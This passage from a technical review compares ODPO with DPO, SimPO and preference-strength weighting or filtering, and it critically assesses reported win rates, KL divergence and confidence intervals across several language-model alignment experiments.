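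KL divergence has to be measured separately on newly sampled responses because it can't be read from the loss. In the sentiment task at β = 0.5, ODPO's average KL divergence was 0.35 with 5,000 training pairs, 3.09 with 7,500 and 18.73 with 10,000. The corresponding rewards were 0.76, 0.87 and 0.89, so the last 2,500 pairs added only 0.02 to the reward while the divergence grew sixfold. DPO had the same problem, with a divergence of 32.32 at 10,000 pairs. When the divergence climbs like this while the reward levels off, the remedies are to stop training earlier, raise β or lower α.

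## Whether ODPO beats DPO

Amini and colleagues tested ODPO in 2024 on three tasks, using models of at most 6 billion parameters released between 2019 and 2021. ODPO clearly beat DPO on the two tasks where a classifier supplied the scores, but its advantage on human-rated summaries may be due to chance. Other researchers have since tried offsets on newer models and found between no gain and a moderate one.

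### Sentiment and toxicity

In the first experiment, Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. They fine-tuned it on IMDB reviews to get a reference model, had that model continue the openings of reviews from the same training set, and scored the continuations with a sentiment classifier. They then trained models with DPO and ODPO at 14 values of β, generated text twice from each model, and plotted reward (the average probability of positive sentiment) against KL divergence. ODPO runs made up 100% of the Pareto front with 5,000 and 10,000 training pairs, and 66% with 7,500.

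These percentages don't give the size of the advantage, and a front may contain only a few runs. A separate comparison at β = 0.5 is more informative. It includes SLiC-HF, the ranking loss with a fixed margin, which Amini and colleagues ran with δ = 1. The ranges in parentheses are 90% confidence intervals:

| Measure | Method | 5,000 pairs | 7,500 pairs | 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | SLiC-HF | 0.71 (0.71–0.72) | 0.81 (0.81–0.82) | 0.85 (0.84–0.86) |
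| Reward | DPO | 0.72 (0.71–0.73) | 0.83 (0.82–0.84) | 0.86 (0.85–0.86) |
| Reward | ODPO | 0.76 (0.75–0.78) | 0.87 (0.87–0.88) | 0.89 (0.88–0.89) |
| KL divergence | SLiC-HF | 0.55 (0.52–0.56) | 3.56 (3.24–3.88) | 209 (86–334) |
| KL divergence | DPO | 0.39 (0.37–0.40) | 4.13 (3.42–5.27) | 32.3 (27.6–36.7) |
| KL divergence | ODPO | 0.35 (0.32–0.39) | 3.09 (2.43–4.04) | 18.7 (12.2–29.7) |

ODPO's reward was 0.03 to 0.04 higher than DPO's at all three sizes, and the intervals don't overlap. The evidence that ODPO also kept the model closer to its starting point is weaker, because the estimates of KL divergence are noisy and the two methods' intervals overlap at every size. Still, ODPO gained reward without any sign of extra divergence, so the gain didn't come only from moving the model further in the same direction as DPO. No SLiC-HF run reached the Pareto front.

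In the second experiment, Amini and colleagues trained GPT-Neo 2.7B to be less toxic. They chose 10,000 prompts likely to provoke toxic text and used a toxicity classifier to form the preference pairs. ODPO accounted for the whole Pareto front with 8,000 and 9,000 pairs, and 57% of it with 10,000. With the two smaller datasets, ODPO cut toxicity almost by half, while DPO left it close to the reference model's level.

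That difference is large, but it disappeared oddly suddenly. Adding 1,000 pairs to 9,000 took DPO from almost no effect to a result close to ODPO's. This suggests that the DPO runs with fewer pairs had stopped just short of learning the task. If so, longer training or a higher learning rate might have fixed them. Amini and colleagues say that ODPO helps most when data is scarce, but their evidence comes mainly from the toxicity runs. In the sentiment table, the reward gap hardly changes with the number of pairs.

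Neither experiment shows why ODPO did better. In the sentiment task, as the previous section explained, the offset mostly reduced the weight of pairs in which both reviews had the same sentiment. DPO might do just as well if it trained only on pairs with opposite sentiments, or if each pair's loss had a fixed weight that was small for near ties. Amini and colleagues ran neither control. In the toxicity task, if the scores were probabilities, no offset was above zero, so ODPO began with a smaller weight than DPO on almost every pair. Its advantage would then have come from how it weighted pairs relative to each other, since it didn't require larger reward gaps than DPO.

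The two random seeds in the sentiment task changed the generated text but not the training, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs, though Amini and colleagues mention "considerable variance" among runs with β below 1. The classifier that labeled the pairs also graded the results. This is a fair test of how well a method optimizes a given score, but it doesn't establish that people would prefer the text.

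### Summarization

The third experiment is closest to ordinary use because the scores were human ratings. Amini and colleagues started from a version of GPT-J 6B that could already summarize Reddit posts and trained it with each method at β = 0.5. They used GPT-4 to compare the resulting summaries of 100 posts with summaries written by people, at five sampling temperatures (higher temperatures make the text more random). ODPO had the higher average win rate at all five, and the researchers describe the difference as significant at temperatures 0 and 0.5.

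GPT-4 also compared the two models' summaries directly:

| Temperature | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODPO's win rate over DPO | 51% | 50% | 62% | 48% | 57% |

With 100 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 10 points either way. Only the 62% win rate falls outside the range of about 40% to 60%. Two equally good models would produce a result at least that lopsided about 2% of the time in a single test, and about 10% of the time at least once in five independent tests.

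The average of the five win rates is 53.6%. The 95% interval would run from 49% to 58% if all 500 comparisons were independent, but the same 100 posts appear at every temperature, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. Distinguishing a true win rate of 53.6% from 50% would take about 1,500 independent comparisons.

At temperature 0, the result also depended on the opponent. ODPO did significantly better than DPO against the human-written summaries, but the two practically tied when compared directly. These results are compatible with a modest advantage for ODPO or with none. Both methods ran at a single value of β, so DPO might have done better with a different one.

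### A reproduction on newer models

Khorasani and colleagues included ODPO as a baseline in their September 2026 paper. They trained instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B on the human-graded pairs of HelpSteer3. Each run made 150 updates on batches of 128 pairs, covering about half of the training set. The ODPO offset was 0.75 for a slight preference, 1.5 for a medium one and 2.25 for a strong one. A separate reward model scored each method's responses against those of DPO on two sets of prompts, with ties counting as half a win.

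The paper also has a baseline called "fixed-margin DPO", whose offset is 1, 2 or 3. Its loss is the ODPO loss with a larger multiplier, so the table below lists it as ODPO. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals for the win rate over DPO:

| Method | 1B, 400 prompts | 1B, 800 prompts | 8B, 400 prompts | 8B, 800 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODPO, 0.75 per grade | 53.9% (49.0–58.6) | 51.4% (47.9–54.8) | 55.5% (50.6–60.3) | 52.8% (49.4–56.2) |
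| ODPO, 1 per grade | 50.5% (45.6–55.4) | 50.6% (47.2–53.9) | 58.1% (53.3–62.9) | 54.8% (51.4–58.2) |
| SimPO | 54.1% (49.1–59.0) | 51.2% (47.7–54.8) | 61.0% (56.1–65.6) | 58.9% (55.6–62.4) |
| Offset with length normalization | – | – | 62.0% (57.3–66.6) | 56.6% (53.1–60.0) |
| Offset with length normalization and learned scale | 62.6% (57.9–67.3) | 61.5% (58.1–64.8) | 68.0% (63.4–72.4) | 65.3% (62.0–68.6) |

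With the multiplier of 0.75, ODPO's win rate was above 50% in all four tests, but only one interval excludes 50%. The two sets of prompts don't overlap, so their results can be combined, giving win rates of 52.2% for the 1B model and 53.7% for the 8B model, each plus or minus about 2.8 points. The 8B result suggests a real but small gain. DPO won 59.4% of the time against the untrained 8B model on the 800 prompts and raised the reward model's average score by 1.15. ODPO raised it by only another 0.07, with an interval that includes zero. Its responses were also 1% to 7% longer than DPO's, which may have helped with this judge.

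The multiplier of 1 did better on the 8B model, where both intervals exclude 50%, but made almost no difference on the 1B model. Khorasani and colleagues had chosen 0.75 using the 1B model, and it may not have suited the 8B model. But the two multipliers are only 2 to 3 points apart at 8B, and picking the better one after seeing the results would exaggerate the gain.

Length normalization appears to matter more than preference strength in these results. SimPO uses no information about strength, yet it did better than both versions of ODPO on the 8B model. It averages over tokens, so a long response doesn't get a large reward gap just for being long. But SimPO also drops the reference model, so normalization may not explain all of its advantage. Adding length normalization to the offsets of 1, 2 and 3 raised the win rates on the 8B model from 58.1% to 62.0% and from 54.8% to 56.6%.

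Khorasani and colleagues' method had the best results. It combines these offsets and length normalization with a learned scale that changes how sharply the loss responds for each prompt. It won 57.7% of direct comparisons with the version without the learned scale, but fitting the scale requires training five additional models.

The paper's two other tests give ODPO less support. When Khorasani and colleagues trained the 1B model on HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset, ODPO won 49.3% of 224 comparisons with DPO, and the multiplier of 1 won 52.2%. They also tested the 8B models trained on HelpSteer3 on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4.1 compared their responses with GPT-4 Turbo's. The length-controlled win rates were 17.3% for ODPO, 16.4% for DPO, 15.7% for the multiplier of 1 and 15.3% for SimPO. With 805 prompts, differences of about a point are within sampling error. SimPO also fell below DPO, unlike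 in the earlier tests, so some of the differences between methods depend on the judge and the prompts.

The main results all come from one training seed, and the confidence intervals reflect only the choice of prompts. Khorasani and colleagues repeated three of their earlier methods with a second seed. The win rates over DPO changed by less than one point, but the average advantage in the reward model's score at least doubled. A single seed therefore gives a rough estimate of the win rate and a poor estimate of the score difference.

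Khorasani and colleagues had reason to want their own method to beat ODPO, but no obvious stake in whether ODPO beats DPO. Their tuning may even have favored ODPO, since they tuned its multiplier but list no search over β for DPO.

The more important limitation is that this reproduction didn't test the logarithmic offset. At the first training step, its offsets give weights of 0.68, 0.82 and 0.90, so the strongest preferences count only 1.3 times as much as the weakest. In the original summarization experiment, the weights ranged from 0.50 to 0.86, and in the sentiment experiment they approached zero for near ties. If ODPO's early success came from ignoring near ties, the reproduction would have missed most of the effect.

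Chittepu and colleagues found that unscaled offsets beat DPO by a wider margin, but they too measured win rates with a reward model and were proposing a competing method. The margin may be wider because the UltraFeedback scores they used distinguish more levels than HelpSteer3's three grades.

### Preference strength as a weight

A simpler way to use preference strength is to multiply each pair's loss by it:

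−m · log σ(r_w − r_l)

Here m is 1, 2 or 3, depending on how strongly annotators preferred the winner. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, compared this loss with the plain loss and with one that subtracts m inside the sigmoid. They trained reward models based on Llama 3.1 70B on 6,766 pairs and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the model must give the better response a higher score:

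| Starting point | Plain loss | Margin | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Reward model already trained on helpfulness ratings | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

Weighting did best from both starting points. The margin had little effect on the overall score, but in the first comparison it raised the safety score from 90.5 to 94.6 and lowered the reasoning score from 97.9 to 94.8. The differences may be partly noise, since Wang and colleagues also used RewardBench to choose which checkpoint of each model to report.

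The two losses direct the training effort to different pairs. For a strong preference (m = 3), the gradient weights are:

| Current difference in reward | −3 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Weight | 2.86 | 0.81 | 0.14 |

Weighting concentrates training on strong preferences that the model gets badly wrong. A margin can't do this, because its gradient weight never exceeds 1, and it trains more on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. Wang and colleagues worry that the high loss on such pairs could lead the model away from correct predictions. The gradient from each pair always widens that pair's gap in the right direction, so this could only happen through its effect on other pairs. Wang and colleagues also expect weighting to be more robust to labeling errors, which are more common among slight preferences.

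Wang and colleagues then used the same three losses for DPO on the 70B model. The version with a margin is ODPO with an unscaled offset. They evaluated the results on three benchmarks with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge:

| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 8.22 | 38.1% | 55.7% |
| Plain DPO | 8.66 | 40.4% | 52.8% |
| DPO with a margin | 8.58 | 41.1% | 52.6% |
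| DPO with weights | 8.74 | 41.0% | 52.9% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that weighting works best, but the differences are too small to support a ranking. The standard error on AlpacaEval is about 1.7 points, and the uncertainty on Arena Hard is nearly 3 points either way. The choice of algorithm mattered more here than preference strength. Reinforcement learning with their best reward model, which used the weighted loss, reached 57.6% on AlpacaEval and 85.0% on Arena Hard.

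This was also a poor test of an offset. The margin run used β = 0.001, so an offset of 3 requires a log-ratio difference of 3,000, which no realistic training run comes close to. The reward gaps would have stayed near zero, and the gradient weights near their starting values of 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95. In effect, Wang and colleagues compared DPO with a version that gave strong preferences 1.3 times the weight of slight ones.

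### Preference strength as a filter

Developers can also use score differences to decide which pairs to train on, as Meta did for Llama 3. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of the minimum difference required. They used Direct Nash Optimization, which in practice repeats DPO on fresh data. In each round, the current model writes several responses to a prompt, and GPT-4o rates these and one of its own from 0 to 6. The method then pairs responses whose ratings are far enough apart.

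Tsai and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for three rounds with five different minimum rating differences. GPT-4o then judged the results against its own responses:

| Minimum rating difference | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs selected | 148,764 | 55,402 | 24,926 | 13,575 | 1,815 |
| Length-controlled win rate | 36.6% | 37.7% | 39.0% | 37.4% | 38.1% |

The untrained model's win rate was 31.7%. Training improved it at all five thresholds, and the resulting win rates differ by at most 2.4 points, which is within the range that Tsai and colleagues treat as suggestive at best for single runs. The strictest filter kept about 1% as many pairs as the loosest, and the model trained on them did no worse.

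A stricter threshold also changes the kind of pair that remains. As the threshold rose, the average rating of preferred responses stayed near 6, but the average for dispreferred responses fell from 3.7 to 0.9. The model made fewer updates as well.

The study has no run without a filter, so it can't show that filtering is better than using every pair. Tsai and colleagues report that the researchers who introduced the method made that comparison and found that filtering helped. Both findings are consistent with ODPO's gains on sentiment coming from giving near ties less weight. Only a comparison between ODPO and DPO on filtered pairs could show whether the offset adds anything beyond that.
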